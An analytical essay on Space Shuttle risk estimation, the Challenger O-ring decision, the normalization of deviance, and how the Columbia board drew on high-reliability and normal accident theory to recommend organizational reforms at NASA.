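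By the usual standard of 95 percent confidence, a clean record rules out any loss rate that would have produced it less than 5 percent of the time. Twenty-four flights without a loss rule out only rates above about 12 percent, and the four flights behind Reagan's declaration rule out only rates above about 53 percent. To support a rate of 1 in 100,000 by counting alone, NASA would have needed about 300,000 flights without a loss, which would take 12,500 years at 24 flights a year. The same arithmetic applies to any short run of clean tests, including tests of AI models.

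A single loss is much more informative, because the chance of losing a Shuttle within 25 flights would have been about 1 in 4,000 if the managers had been right and 22 percent if the engineers had been.

Engineers can estimate risk by testing parts and studying near misses as well as by counting losses. Feynman pointed out that a vehicle with a real risk near 1 in 100 will show signs of trouble well before it crashes. The Shuttle had shown many such signs, but managers counted the flights as successes and gave too little weight to what had gone wrong during them.

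NASA later concluded that even the engineers had been optimistic. A study by the Shuttle program's safety office, reported by the space history website collectSPACE in February 2011, put the risk at 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16, the last of which was Challenger's. If those figures are right, NASA had about a 7 percent chance of completing its first 24 flights safely and should have expected to lose two or three Shuttles in 25 flights. It lost one, so the true risk may have been somewhat lower. The estimates come from a model that draws on thirty years of hindsight, and nobody can check them directly.

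The program lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68, which is compatible with a constant loss rate of about 0.2 to 5 percent per flight. If the managers' figure had been correct, the chance of two or more losses in 135 flights would have been about one in a million.

### The case for the label, and the Columbia board's verdict

NASA could not have kept testing the Shuttle forever. Taxpayers had paid for a vehicle that would launch payloads, and no number of test flights would have taught engineers everything about it. No vehicle would ever carry a satellite if its flights first had to be free of surprises. Even on the program's second-to-last mission, in 2011, a small object came off during launch and a brief fire broke out between two tires on landing.

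NASA could have carried satellites and still treated each flight as a test. It could have flown only professional astronauts, promised fewer launches, and refused to launch again until engineers had studied the last flight. The Rogers Commission recommended something close to this when it asked for a list of inspections that must be done before any further launch, and for a flight rate that matched NASA's resources. NASA would have flown less often, each flight would have cost more, and some customers would have gone elsewhere. Customers left anyway after Challenger. Reagan took NASA out of the business of launching private satellites in August 1986, and the Air Force stopped relying on the Shuttle.

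Using NASA's final risk model, Hamlin (2011) found in *Shuttle Risk Progression* that the Shuttle's risk hardly improved over the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with its main causes. This casts doubt on the idea that a vehicle becomes safer simply because it keeps flying. The risk fell in steps, chiefly after the two accidents, and by the end of the program it had dropped by almost a factor of ten.

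The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) includes the "operational" label among the accident's causes, listing "mischaracterizations of the Shuttle as operational rather than developmental" alongside tight budgets and schedule pressure. The Board noted that after 1986 NASA no longer described the Shuttle as operational in the way an airliner is, but still planned as if a Shuttle could be ready on or near whatever date managers set. This suggests that the promises behind the label did more harm than the label.

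## Challenger and the normalization of deviance, 1977–1996

Inspectors found evidence of heat on the booster seals after 14 of the 24 flights before Challenger's last. Managers had counted this and other signs of trouble as successes. On January 28, 1986, hot gas leaked through a joint in Challenger's right booster, and the vehicle broke apart 73 seconds after launch.

Engineers had known since 1977 that the joint did not move as its designers expected, but NASA kept flying with it. The Rogers Commission blamed managers who kept bad news to themselves. Diane Vaughan, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), instead blamed the normalization of deviance, her term for the gradual process by which a group comes to treat unexpected technical results as acceptable.

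### How the joint worked, and how it failed

Technicians in Florida stacked four segments to make each booster's motor. At the three joints between them, called field joints, a tongue on the rim of one segment's steel case slid into a slot on the rim of the next. Two rubber O-rings, each about 0.28 inch thick, ran around each joint to close the narrow gap between tongue and slot. Putty on the inner side kept the flame away from the rubber.

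The joint had to seal in a fraction of a second. At ignition, rising pressure drove the putty outward and compressed the air in front of the primary O-ring. The air pushed the ring into the gap and sealed it. If the primary ring failed, the pressure was supposed to seat the secondary ring behind it in the same way.

Morton Thiokol, the Utah company that made the motors, expected the pressure inside a burning motor to push the joint's steel surfaces together. In 1977 its engineers filled a case with water at one and a half times that pressure, and the surfaces instead moved apart by as much as 0.052 inch. This movement, which engineers called joint rotation, meant that the O-rings had to spring outward fast enough to follow the steel, and that the secondary ring might lose contact altogether.

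Rubber springs back more slowly when it is cold. In early 1985 Thiokol squeezed an O-ring between metal plates and then drew the plates apart roughly as the joint would open. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with the plates. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact when the engineers stopped the test after ten minutes. Thiokol told Marshall Space Flight Center, which oversaw the boosters, that the secondary ring would serve as a backup for the first 0.17 seconds after ignition but had only a slight chance of sealing after 0.33 seconds. If cold delayed the primary ring for long enough, the primary could fail when the secondary was unlikely to seal.

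According to a U.S. House of Representatives report, gas probably reached Challenger's primary ring through a hole in the putty. The secondary ring had come off its seat, either because the joint rotated while the rubber was stiff or because ice had formed in the joint. About seven inches of rain had fallen while the Shuttle stood on the pad.

### How NASA accepted the damage

Marshall's engineers objected first. In October 1977 Leon Ray called it "unacceptable" to leave the joint unchanged and recommended a redesign. He then drafted two memos warning that leaks could be catastrophic, and his branch chief signed them in 1978 and 1979. The Rogers Commission found no reply to either memo. Thiokol disputed Marshall's measurements of how far the joint opened, and the two sides were still waiting for a test to settle the disagreement when Challenger launched.

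In November 1980 NASA rated the joint "Criticality 1R", meaning that its failure could destroy the vehicle but that it had a backup, the secondary ring. According to the same entry, nobody could verify the backup once the motor passed about 40 percent of its maximum pressure. After more tests, Marshall's managers dropped the R in December 1982. NASA's rules required a backup for a part like this, so the program needed a waiver. Headquarters approved one on March 28, 1983, a week before the next launch. Michael Weeks, who signed it, said that people in the program had thought of the booster as "probably one of the least worrisome things we had". Glynn Lunney, then the Shuttle program manager, believed that the secondary ring would still work unless the parts fit together unusually badly. The joint was still listed as 1R in some documents long afterward.

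The designers had expected no hot gas to touch the O-rings, but on the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, gas eroded a primary ring by 0.053 inch. Nobody reported this at the headquarters review for the next flight. When erosion appeared again in February 1984, Thiokol calculated that a jet of gas could remove at most 0.090 inch, and a laboratory test showed that a ring missing 0.095 inch still sealed. Managers accepted erosion on future flights because of this margin of about 5 percent. A later test showed that a ring could lose 0.125 inch and still seal. But the calculation assumed that the primary ring had already sealed when the jet struck it. Gas that got past the ring before it sealed, which engineers called blow-by, could remove rubber much faster.

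NASA's leak test was probably adding to the damage. Before launch, technicians pumped air between the two rings to check them, and NASA had raised the pressure because the putty could hide a bad seal. But the higher pressure blew holes in the putty, and hot gas could later reach the rubber through them. In the joints at the motor nozzles, which also had two O-rings, the share of flights with damage rose from 12 percent to 56 and then 88 percent as the test pressure went from 50 to 100 and then 200 pounds per square inch. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, agreed that the test could cause the erosion. He and Thiokol preferred some erosion to launching with a ring that could not seal at all. That choice was defensible, but it meant they now expected damage on most flights.

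The flight of January 24, 1985, launched with its joints at about 53°F, the coldest so far. Gas got past the primary ring in two field joints and, for the first time, heated a secondary ring. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, found the grease between the rings "jet black" along a large part of the joint. Thiokol told Marshall that cold made this blow-by more likely and that it might recur on the next flight, but concluded that "the condition is not desirable but is acceptable". At the headquarters review two weeks later, nobody mentioned the cold. The justification for flying relied partly on the joint's redundancy, even though the joint had officially lacked redundancy for two years.

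A flight that April contradicted the margin argument. A primary ring in a nozzle joint never sealed and lost 0.171 inch, almost twice the supposed maximum. The secondary ring stopped the gas but lost 0.032 inch. Mulloy imposed a launch constraint, a formal bar to flying until the project solved the problem or justified going ahead, and then waived it for every flight that followed, including Challenger's last. He thought the leak test had missed a ring that could not seal because it used the older, lower pressure, and that testing at the higher pressure would prevent a repeat. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, suggested that if the erosion calculation had failed for the nozzle joint, it was suspect for the field joints too. Even with the higher test pressure, gas got past a primary ring in a nozzle joint on three of the eight flights that used it, according to the Commission's table.

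In July Boisjoly wrote to Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, that if the same problem occurred in a field joint, it would be a "jump ball" whether the joint held, and people could die. In August Thiokol and Marshall managers briefed headquarters in detail. They called the seals a critical problem but recommended flying while engineers worked on a solution. Thiokol set up a task force, but its members struggled to get help from the rest of the company. One manager, Robert Ebeling, began an October report with "HELP!" In December Thiokol asked NASA to close the problem in its tracking system, although nobody had fixed it. When the Commission asked Brian Russell of Thiokol why, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it."

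### The teleconference of January 27, 1986

NASA was already behind schedule. *Analysis of NASA's Post-Challenger Response and Relationship to the Columbia Accident* (Gregory, Marcellino and Moyer, 2006) lists three postponements after December 23, then a launch attempt on January 27 that failed partly because of a faulty hatch handle. The forecast for launch time the next morning was about 26°F. Ebeling heard this in Utah and called a meeting of Thiokol's engineers, who thought that was far too cold for the seals.

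At 8:45 that evening, Eastern time, Thiokol's staff in Utah began a conference call with NASA managers at Marshall and Kennedy. According to the Rogers Commission, they went through about 14 charts, some handwritten, on damage from earlier flights and tests of cold rubber. Boisjoly argued that cold would delay the primary ring's seal until the secondary could no longer back it up. Lund then recommended not launching until the O-rings were at 53°F or warmer, because no Shuttle had flown with them colder.

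Someone pointed out that gas had also got past the seals the previous October, at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that the soot from the cold flight was much worse, but he could not quantify his concern when NASA asked him to. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against Thiokol's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, and that NASA might have to wait until April under it.

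Mulloy had a point, because 53°F was just the coldest temperature NASA had tried. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at Kennedy, understood why NASA questioned that number, but not how it could accept a launch below 40°F, which was, as he understood it, the lowest temperature the motor was qualified for. Mulloy answered that the 40°F limit applied to the propellant's average temperature. McDonald called this asinine, since so much propellant would cool by only a few degrees even in several hours of extreme cold.

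Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued against launching, Boisjoly with photographs and Thompson with a sketch of the joint, until they decided nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the most senior Thiokol manager there, said they had to make a management decision, and told Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Four managers then agreed to launch. They reasoned that the primary ring could lose much more rubber than it ever had in a field joint and still seal, and that if it failed to seal, the secondary ring would be in position. At about 11 p.m. Thiokol told NASA to go ahead. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's boss, asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

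Lund later explained that Thiokol had always had to show Marshall that it was ready to fly, but that night "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready." He could not do so. Feynman pointed out how hard this would have been. Five of the six field joints on the two boosters held the next morning, so a proof that the cold would make the seals fail would have been wrong about most of them. At best, the engineers could have shown that the risk was too high.

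That night Mulloy and Reinartz called Arnold Aldrich, who ran the Shuttle program, about bad weather facing the booster recovery ships, but they did not mention the O-rings. At five in the morning they told Marshall's director that Thiokol had raised a concern and that they had resolved it. Aldrich approved the launch without knowing that Thiokol had objected, as did the launch director and the head of human spaceflight at headquarters.

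### The flights left out of the comparison

When managers compared O-ring damage with temperature that night, they looked only at flights that had suffered damage. Seven flights had shown signs of heat or damage in a field joint, at temperatures from 53°F to 75°F, with no obvious pattern. The pattern appeared only when the Commission later included the flights without damage.

| Joint temperature at launch | Flights with field-joint damage | Flights without |
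|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 0 |
| 66°F or above | 3 | 16 |

The table leaves out one flight whose boosters sank. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is 7/23 × 6/22 × 5/21 × 4/20, or about 1 in 250. Leak-test pressure complicates this, because all four cold flights came after NASA raised the pressure in the field joints. But of the 15 flights at the higher pressure, all four cold ones and only two of the eleven warm ones had damage, a split that would occur by chance about once in 90 times. These odds somewhat overstate the evidence, since they rest on few flights and a temperature cutoff chosen after seeing the results. They are still strong evidence for Boisjoly's claim, and anyone on the call with the flight records could have calculated the odds by hand.

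The statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley made a fuller analysis in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989), using logistic regression, which fits a curve relating the probability of an event to some other quantity, here chiefly temperature. They estimated at least a 13 percent chance that a field joint would fail catastrophically at 31°F, the Commission's estimate of the temperature of Challenger's joints, and about a 2 percent chance at 60°F. The 31°F figure is an extrapolation, because no earlier flight had been within 20 degrees of that temperature. If it is roughly right, waiting for a warmer day would have removed most of the danger, but Challenger was still likely to survive a launch in the cold, which would have given managers one more successful flight to cite.

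### Misconduct or conformity

The Rogers Commission concluded that the decision process was seriously flawed. It found that Marshall's managers tended to contain problems instead of reporting them upward, that launch constraints had been waived at the expense of safety, and that Thiokol's managers had reversed themselves "to accommodate a major customer". In a chapter titled "The Silent Safety Program", it described safety staff who depended for money and authority on the organization they were checking, and whose numbers NASA had cut while the flight rate rose. It blamed NASA's leaders for setting a launch schedule without giving the program the resources to meet it. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of Marshall, the Commission believed that the managers had known, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous.

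A manager who knew the joint was likely to fail and flew anyway is guilty of misconduct, while one who should have known may have been sincerely wrong. Vaughan expected to find misconduct, as Jones recounts, but found that many apparent violations, such as the waivers, had complied with NASA's rules. She concluded that "it was conformity, not deviance, that caused the disaster".

The history of the joint fits much of Vaughan's explanation in *System Effects*, a later chapter on both Shuttle accidents. After a flight with damage, the next often had less or none, which persuaded engineers that they understood the problem. The alarming results of the January 1985 flight seemed unlikely to recur, and Thiokol noted that the flight had followed the worst temperature change in Florida's history. Once damage became frequent, engineers considered it normal for the booster. Senior reviewers depended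 on the booster project for their information, so each review tended to confirm what the project had already decided. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy, because the organization's structure obscured how serious the problem was without anyone needing to lie. She also traces the schedule pressure to budgets set by the White House and Congress, which the Commission did not list among the causes.

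But Vaughan overstates how far people followed the rules and how widely they understood the problem. NASA's procedures required Marshall to report launch constraints to Aldrich's office, but his office apparently never heard of this one. She writes that everyone at the agency knew about the erosion and its history. Yet John Young, the chief astronaut, called the joint's seal "the secret seal", and NASA's chief engineer, Milton Silveira, said he would have insisted on a redesign if he had known in 1982 that the joint had no reliable backup.

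Some critics go further than the Commission and argue that managers knowingly risked the crew's lives. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* reports a claim that Thiokol's executives feared losing a new booster contract, and another that NASA wanted the Shuttle in orbit for the president's State of the Union address that evening. Nobody has proved the second claim. The critics' best evidence is Lund's conduct. He had received Boisjoly's warning about loss of life and had written in August that a leak at any joint would be catastrophic, yet he reversed his recommendation in half an hour with little new information.

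Vaughan replies to such critics that the managers believed the joint was safe enough. NASA stopped flying to repair defects that it saw as clear threats, such as a cracked fuel duct, so its managers were not indifferent to danger. The people who had accepted the O-ring risk still defended their reasoning after the accident, though this is weak evidence because they also had reputations to protect. Her best argument is that NASA moved or retired the managers responsible, but 17 years after the accident others accepted damage from foam in much the same way.

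The managers knew they were taking some risk, since the waiver paperwork stated that a leak could kill the crew, but there is no good evidence that they thought the danger was anywhere near 13 percent. Vaughan's account therefore seems to explain the years before the launch better. It explains less about the night of January 27, when managers faced a new condition that their contractor had told them to avoid, and did not tell the people who had to approve the launch.

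### Recognizing normalization before an accident

Every Shuttle flight produced unexpected results, and engineers had to accept some of them. Vaughan's idea is useful before an accident only if someone can distinguish the normalization of deviance from reasonable engineering judgment without hindsight.

Normalization of deviance can show in how an organization responds when a result exceeds a stated limit. Engineers may reasonably revise the limit if they have found the cause and tested the remedy. After erosion on the April 1985 flight exceeded the supposed maximum, NASA had an explanation and a remedy, but blow-by continued and NASA kept launching. Another sign is a justification that contradicts the organization's own records, as when managers cited a backup that NASA had officially stopped counting on. A third is a failure to answer informed objections or to test a part under the conditions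 it will face. In 1980 a NASA review committee asked for full-scale motor firings with the propellant at 40°F to 90°F, and the program replied that the tests already done or planned were enough. An outsider with access to the files could have seen all of this by the end of August 1985.

Such an outsider would probably have found similar signs around other parts of the Shuttle, including its engines' turbine blades, which cracked but never destroyed a vehicle. Jones complains that accident investigators make causes look obvious in hindsight and neglect how often such vehicles fail anyway. Vaughan's evidence is open to a related objection, because she studied two problems that ended in disaster, just as the Berkeley researchers chose organizations that were already safe. To learn how well these signs predict accidents, someone would have to look for them in the problems that NASA accepted without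 losing a crew.

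## How the Columbia board used the two theories, 2003

Columbia broke apart while returning to Earth on February 1, 2003. Foam from the fuel tank had knocked a hole in the front edge of its left wing during launch, and the hole let in hot gas during reentry. While Columbia was in orbit, managers had turned down engineers' requests for pictures of the damage. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, a thirteen-member group led by retired admiral Harold Gehman, investigated for seven months and concluded that NASA's organization had as much to do with the accident as the foam.

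The board drew on both high-reliability theory and normal accident theory for a standard to measure NASA against and some idea of what to change. It did not set out to test either theory.

### Why the board did not stop at the foam

The board believed that most accident investigations find the part that broke and then the person most closely connected with it. The organization repairs the part, replaces or retrains the person, and wrongly believes it has solved the problem. NASA's experience after replacing the managers responsible for Challenger supported this criticism.

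The board still held individuals accountable, but it thought retirements and transfers would not prevent a third accident. Some of its staff went further. In *NASA Revisited*, Vaughan (2006) recalls a colleague describing the manager who refused the pictures as "just the person who happened to be standing there at the time". The investigation could not establish that another manager would have made the same decision.

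The board's statement of organizational causes starts with the compromises that won approval for the Shuttle. Years of tight budgets, changing priorities and schedule pressure followed. Officials wrongly described the vehicle as operational, and the country never agreed on what human spaceflight was for. Under these conditions, people came to rely on past success instead of testing to find out why hardware fell short of its requirements. Barriers within NASA kept safety information and dissenting opinions from the people who needed them. Nobody managed the program's parts as a whole, and an informal chain of command developed outside the rules.

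Vaughan points out that everything in the statement except the informal chain of command applies equally well to Challenger. The statement doesn't rank the causes, so it is little help in deciding which to fix first.

### What it took from each theory

The board said neither theory was "entirely appropriate" for understanding the accident. It consulted Karlene Roberts and Karl Weick from the Berkeley project. It also heard from Nancy Leveson, who published a criticism of both theories with her colleagues six years later. Charles Perrow is not on the board's lists of experts, although its report cites his book.

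The board drew on high-reliability theory to describe the culture NASA ought to have. Its people should believe that they can prevent serious accidents. They should also learn from their own and other organizations' mistakes, and train until they know when to follow central direction and when to let local experts solve a problem.

The board took from normal accident theory the idea that adding another layer of protection is not always the best choice, because each additional warning system makes an organization more complex and the new parts can interact in ways nobody intended. The board also accepted that capable, well-meaning people may act harmfully under extreme demands.

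The board's account is partly imprecise. It described high-reliability theory as working from the bottom up, so that reliable components add up to a safe system. But the Berkeley researchers had studied how people on an aircraft carrier catch one another's errors, not how reliable the components were. Reliable components also don't guarantee a safe system, since Mars Polar Lander was lost even though all its parts worked as specified.

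The board's treatment of Perrow is also odd. It said the Shuttle program must not think of accidents as inevitable, because managers who did might accept risks they could have prevented. That is a reason to keep managers from believing Perrow's theory, but it isn't evidence against it. A page later, the board conceded that organizations with hazardous technology "cannot sustain accident-free performance indefinitely", which is close to what Perrow had said. The two positions are compatible only as practical advice to treat every accident as preventable while remaining suspicious of every safeguard.

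### The six considerations

The board judged the Shuttle program against six considerations it chose from this research. The first was commitment to a safety culture. NASA officials told the board that any employee could stop work at the first hint of a problem, but the program's records showed less vigilance. The program listed 4,222 possible failures in its most serious categories and had granted waivers for 3,233 of them. NASA had not reviewed more than a third of these waivers in ten years.

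The second was the ability to operate in both centralized and decentralized ways. NASA often did this well, and the board praised Mission Control's problem-solving. But the Debris Assessment Team, the engineers who studied the foam strike, had a vague assignment and little direct contact with the Mission Management Team, which made the decisions. The board thought this lack of direct contact harmed communication about the damage more than anything else did.

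Communication was the third consideration. The engineers gave a 40-minute briefing, and the Mission Management Team then heard a three-minute version. One slide had a heading suggesting that the test data erred on the side of caution. At the bottom it disclosed that the foam was about 640 times larger than the pieces used in those tests. (Later analysis put the figure at 400.)

The fourth was avoiding oversimplification. Over 22 years, managers came to call foam strikes a maintenance issue, because technicians expected to replace damaged tiles after every flight. The label was reasonable for most tiles, but not for the front edge of the wing, where damage was far more dangerous. An influential tile expert assured managers there was no danger, although he was not an expert on the wing's edge.

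The fifth was conditioning by success. Managers assumed, without studying the question, that nobody could help a damaged Shuttle in orbit, so they made no plans for one. SpaceRef's *Beyond the Widget* (2004), an article by board member Duane Deal, shows how past flights had also misled them about the foam. The piece that hit Columbia came from the left bipod ramp, a wedge of insulation on the tank. NASA believed that this ramp had shed foam on 5 of 113 flights, or 1 in 23. The board had the launch film reviewed and found two more cases. It also found that only 72 flights had usable pictures, and that NASA had counted the others as flights with no foam loss. The corrected rate was about 1 in 10.

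The last was redundancy, by which the board mainly meant second and third checks on the same work. NASA had cut government inspections from more than 40,000 per launch to just over 8,000. According to Deal, one inspector who looked beyond his assigned checks found an engine mount with a part meant only for ground tests, then faced threats for working "out of his box".

This last consideration partly conflicts with the warning about added safeguards. An independent inspector probably adds less complexity than another automatic alarm, but the board offered no general way to tell a useful check from one that only makes the organization harder to understand.

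The board also chose its standard for judging NASA after it knew how the flight had ended. It admitted that NASA was, in most cases, extremely aggressive in reducing threats to safety. A similar search through the records of a successful flight might have found many of the same faults.

### Naval Reactors, SUBSAFE and the Aerospace Corporation

The board compared NASA with three organizations to show that a better arrangement was possible. Before the accident, NASA's administrator, Sean O'Keefe, had begun an exchange with the Navy to compare safety programs.

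Naval Reactors is the joint Navy and Department of Energy organization responsible for the reactors in American warships, from research to disposal. Its director serves at least eight years, and it records the reason for every technical requirement. Contractors submit written recommendations that other experts have reviewed, whereas NASA often relied on slides. Naval Reactors' leaders encourage dissent, and if nobody disagrees with a proposal, management must examine it critically. Since 1996, Naval Reactors had taught the lessons of Challenger to more than 5,000 of its people. NASA did not use any of its own accidents this way to train new engineers or future managers.

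The Navy began SUBSAFE, its program to prevent flooding in submarines, two months after the Thresher sank in 1963. The board praised the program's clear requirements, which the Navy seldom waived, and its separate organization for checking compliance. A program manager could not adjust a requirement without approval from the people responsible for it. SUBSAFE was also relatively immune to budget pressure, which NASA could not arrange for itself.

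The Aerospace Corporation, a federally funded research center, checks rockets for the Air Force. Its engineers follow each vehicle from the design requirements to the review after the flight, and have laboratories for their own analysis. Before launch, the company sends the Air Force a letter saying it has independently verified that the vehicle is ready.

The board supported these choices with figures. Naval Reactors had gone more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. The Air Force's rockets failed in 2.9 percent of launches, compared with 14.6 percent for commercial launches. The board credited the Aerospace Corporation with significantly reducing engineering errors.

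Naval reactors ran for 5,500 reactor-years without an accident. By the same calculation that showed 24 Shuttle flights to be weak evidence of safety, this record rules out, with 95 percent confidence, any constant accident rate above about 1 in 1,800 per reactor-year. The reactors were therefore very safe, but the record cannot show whether that was because of open dissent, long-serving directors, good design or a familiar technology.

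The launch figures are weaker evidence. They come from an Aerospace Corporation briefing, and the board did not say how many launches they covered. If the Air Force had made 35 launches, for example, a 2.9 percent failure rate would mean one failure, and a second would double the rate. Commercial companies may also have flown newer rockets or spent less on each one. And the Shuttle's record was no worse than the Air Force's. Counting Columbia, NASA had lost two Shuttles in 113 flights, or 1.8 percent, and only one of them during launch.

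A fair test would compare similar programs with and without independent engineers, or the same program before and after it acquired them. The board had neither comparison, and like the Berkeley researchers, it had picked organizations with good records. Its examples do show that an organization can take control of technical requirements away from program managers and still operate ships and launch rockets into orbit. People later disputed whether a reactor program was a fair standard for NASA.

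### Challenger and Columbia compared

Chapter 8 of the report, "History As Cause", argues that NASA made the same mistake twice. Sally Ride, who served on both investigations, noticed what she called "echoes" of Challenger, but Vaughan did the most to develop them into an argument. According to Vaughan, Gehman read her book on Challenger two weeks after the Columbia accident and recommended it to his colleagues. She testified in April and joined the staff that summer.

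The draft outline ranked the social causes in order of importance, and Vaughan persuaded Gehman to treat them as equal and connected. Gehman objected that history was "a scene setter, not a cause", so she offered to write a chapter showing that it was a cause. He accepted her draft in July, and the board later spent four hours reviewing it line by line. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, a NASA history, says she wrote most of the finished chapter.

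The board concluded that the normalization of deviance had led to both accidents, and that it began each time with a decision to tolerate damage that violated the design. When a new danger appeared, managers asked Columbia's engineers to prove that it was unsafe to continue, just as Marshall's managers had asked Thiokol's. Columbia's engineers could not prove this without the pictures their managers had refused. Both times, a senior manager asked whether anyone had anything to add, and nobody spoke. No safety officer took part in the Challenger teleconference, and those at the Columbia meetings listened and agreed.

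The two cases also differed. The Challenger discussion involved 34 people and ended in under three hours, whereas the engineers who studied Columbia had days to work and freely formed their own groups. SpaceRef reports that Columbia's managers held those engineers to strict procedures but were lax about their own, meeting only five times in 16 days although the rules required daily meetings. The board also found no series of increasingly worried memos about foam like the ones the booster engineers had written.

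In 1982 NASA moved the booster joint from Criticality 1R to the more serious Criticality 1. The chapter says at one point that NASA demoted the joint from 1 to 1R, much as managers came to call foam strikes a maintenance issue, and this error makes the two histories look more alike than they were.

Vaughan had developed her theory to explain the Challenger accident, and she was writing the official account of Columbia, so the account's agreement with her theory is not independent confirmation. But she did not simply fit the facts to her theory. When she testified, she had seen no evidence that schedule pressure had directly affected decisions about Columbia, and she counted this as a difference from Challenger. An investigator for the board later found such evidence.

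The board's investigators also examined problems for which NASA had stopped flying, sometimes for months, such as faulty wiring and cracked metal balls in the supports of fuel lines. NASA had the same culture, budget and schedule in these cases. The board attributed the difference to engineers seeing a clear threat to the mission. This comparison is more useful than a study of two disasters alone, though it leaves out the problems that NASA accepted without losing a crew.

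### What the board recommended

The Shuttle program controlled its own cost, schedule, safety, technical requirements and waivers. The board made three organizational recommendations to divide that power.

First, the board recommended that NASA create an independent technical authority, funded by headquarters and with no responsibility for cost or schedule. It would set the program's technical standards and be the only body able to waive them. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly, analyze hazards across the whole vehicle, and verify for itself that each Shuttle was ready to launch. This proposal went further than the right of appeal that Apollo's engineers had, because a manager who wanted a waiver would have to persuade someone who gained nothing from an on-time launch.

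Second, the safety office at headquarters should have its own money and direct authority over everyone who worked on Shuttle safety. The Rogers Commission had asked for much the same thing in 1986. NASA created the office, but the safety staff at its field centers still depended on money from the programs they were checking. One official in Houston held four safety roles at once, and at one review he was supposed to give an independent assessment of his own work.

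Third, NASA should reorganize the Shuttle's integration office, which was responsible for making the parts of the vehicle work together, so that it also covered the orbiter. The foam came from a tank managed in Alabama and hit an orbiter managed in Houston. The orbiter's managers usually sent no representative to the integration office's meetings, and no office had continuous responsibility for the foam problem.

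The technical authority was the most important of the three because independence alone would not have been enough. Safety officers attended the Columbia meetings, but they could not do their own detailed analysis, and the program's engineers almost always knew more than they did. At Naval Reactors, the engineers who own the requirements are also responsible for safety. The board wanted NASA to have people who could understand a technical argument and had the authority to reject it.

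### Why it chose to change the structure

The board considered two other courses. One was for NASA to revise its policies and procedures, which had some merit, but the board thought it too limited. NASA had changed many procedures after Challenger, yet its leaders had kept talking about safety while they cut the safety staff, and employees could see that the cuts mattered more than the talk. An engineer who depends on a program for money will find it hard to oppose it, however sincerely its manager asks for dissent.

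The other course was to ground the Shuttle as too dangerous. The board rejected this because it was committed to human space exploration and believed the Shuttle could and should keep flying. The decision was partly a judgment about whether exploration was worth the risk, which neither theory of accidents could settle.

At the April hearing, Gehman pointed out that two pieces of Vaughan's advice were hard to combine. She had said that people would not behave differently unless the organization changed, but also that changing an organization has unintended consequences. Chapter 8 repeats both points and warns that errors become more likely at first, while old and new ways of working compete, and that added complexity creates new ways to fail. The board decided that leaving the program in charge of its own waivers was worse than taking the risks of restructuring.

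None of the three recommendations could relieve the pressure from outside NASA. The board told the White House and Congress to accept their share of responsibility and to match NASA's goals to its resources, but it had no power to make them. When Vaughan later told a House committee that the agency would stay under pressure without more money, one person grew angry that Congress was getting some of the blame.

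The board was also much more specific about structure than about culture, which it hoped would improve once the structure did. NASA's leaders therefore had to work out for themselves what else to change, and when Vaughan met them after the report came out, they did not know how to do this.

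## Was the high-reliability standard the right one for NASA? The debate since 2003

The Columbia board wanted NASA to become more like organizations that had run dangerous technology for decades with very few accidents. Arjen Boin and Paul Schulman, who study public organizations, thought the board had set NASA an impossible standard. Nancy Leveson, whom the board had consulted, thought the theory behind the standard rested on a misunderstanding of safety. Diane Vaughan, who had helped write the board's report, doubted that reforms inside NASA would last while outside pressures stayed the same.

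### Could NASA ever have qualified?

Boin and Schulman (2008), in *Assessing NASA's Safety Culture*, argue that the board misread and misapplied the research. They conclude that NASA's human spaceflight programs have never been a high-reliability organization and never could be. Schulman had taken part in the early high-reliability studies, so this criticism came from within the field.

There is a good case for their conclusion. The organizations in the Berkeley studies ran familiar technology and could usually stop work when conditions looked bad. Air traffic controllers can hold aircraft on the ground, and a utility can shut down a reactor. NASA can postpone a launch, but engineers learn some of what they need to know about a new spacecraft only by flying it, so NASA has to fly before they fully understand it.

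Even early NASA lacked some of what high-reliability theory describes. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, the agency's first reliability office depended on the human spaceflight program for funding and no longer existed by 1963. For the next few years, each program's contractors and project offices monitored their own risks.

Boin and Schulman propose assessing NASA as a "reliability-seeking organization" instead. The term suggests an organization that pursues safety alongside goals that conflict with it and cannot expect a nearly perfect record. On that reading, a reviewer would ask how well NASA discovers its risks and chooses which to accept, and would not treat every accident as proof of failure.

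Boin's later work with van Eeten, *The Resilient Organization* (2013), gives a better idea of what this would require. It compares NASA with the California Independent System Operator, which runs most of the state's electricity grid. During California's 2000–2001 electricity crisis, the markets that scheduled power broke down, and operators sometimes had to find, at the last minute, about 10,000 of the 40,000 megawatts they needed. They brought analysts into the control room to help and illegally called power companies off the record to warn them how close the grid was to collapse. Blackouts stayed at about the level of earlier years.

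Boin and van Eeten found that NASA had most of the features of a high-reliability organization, including skilled engineers, elaborate reviews and a strong fear of losing a crew. It lacked a way to deal with doubts that respected engineers could not support with data. NASA insisted on hard evidence because nobody can prove an experimental spacecraft safe, and engineers left to themselves would keep testing it indefinitely. But this requirement also meant that Roger Boisjoly's worry about cold O-rings counted for little when he could not quantify it.

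A reliability-seeking NASA would therefore need a rule for handling unproven doubts. It could not cancel a flight for every one, but it could consider how much checking or waiting would disrupt the program. Delaying Challenger until a warmer day, or asking for pictures of Columbia's wing, would have been a small disruption compared with losing a crew.

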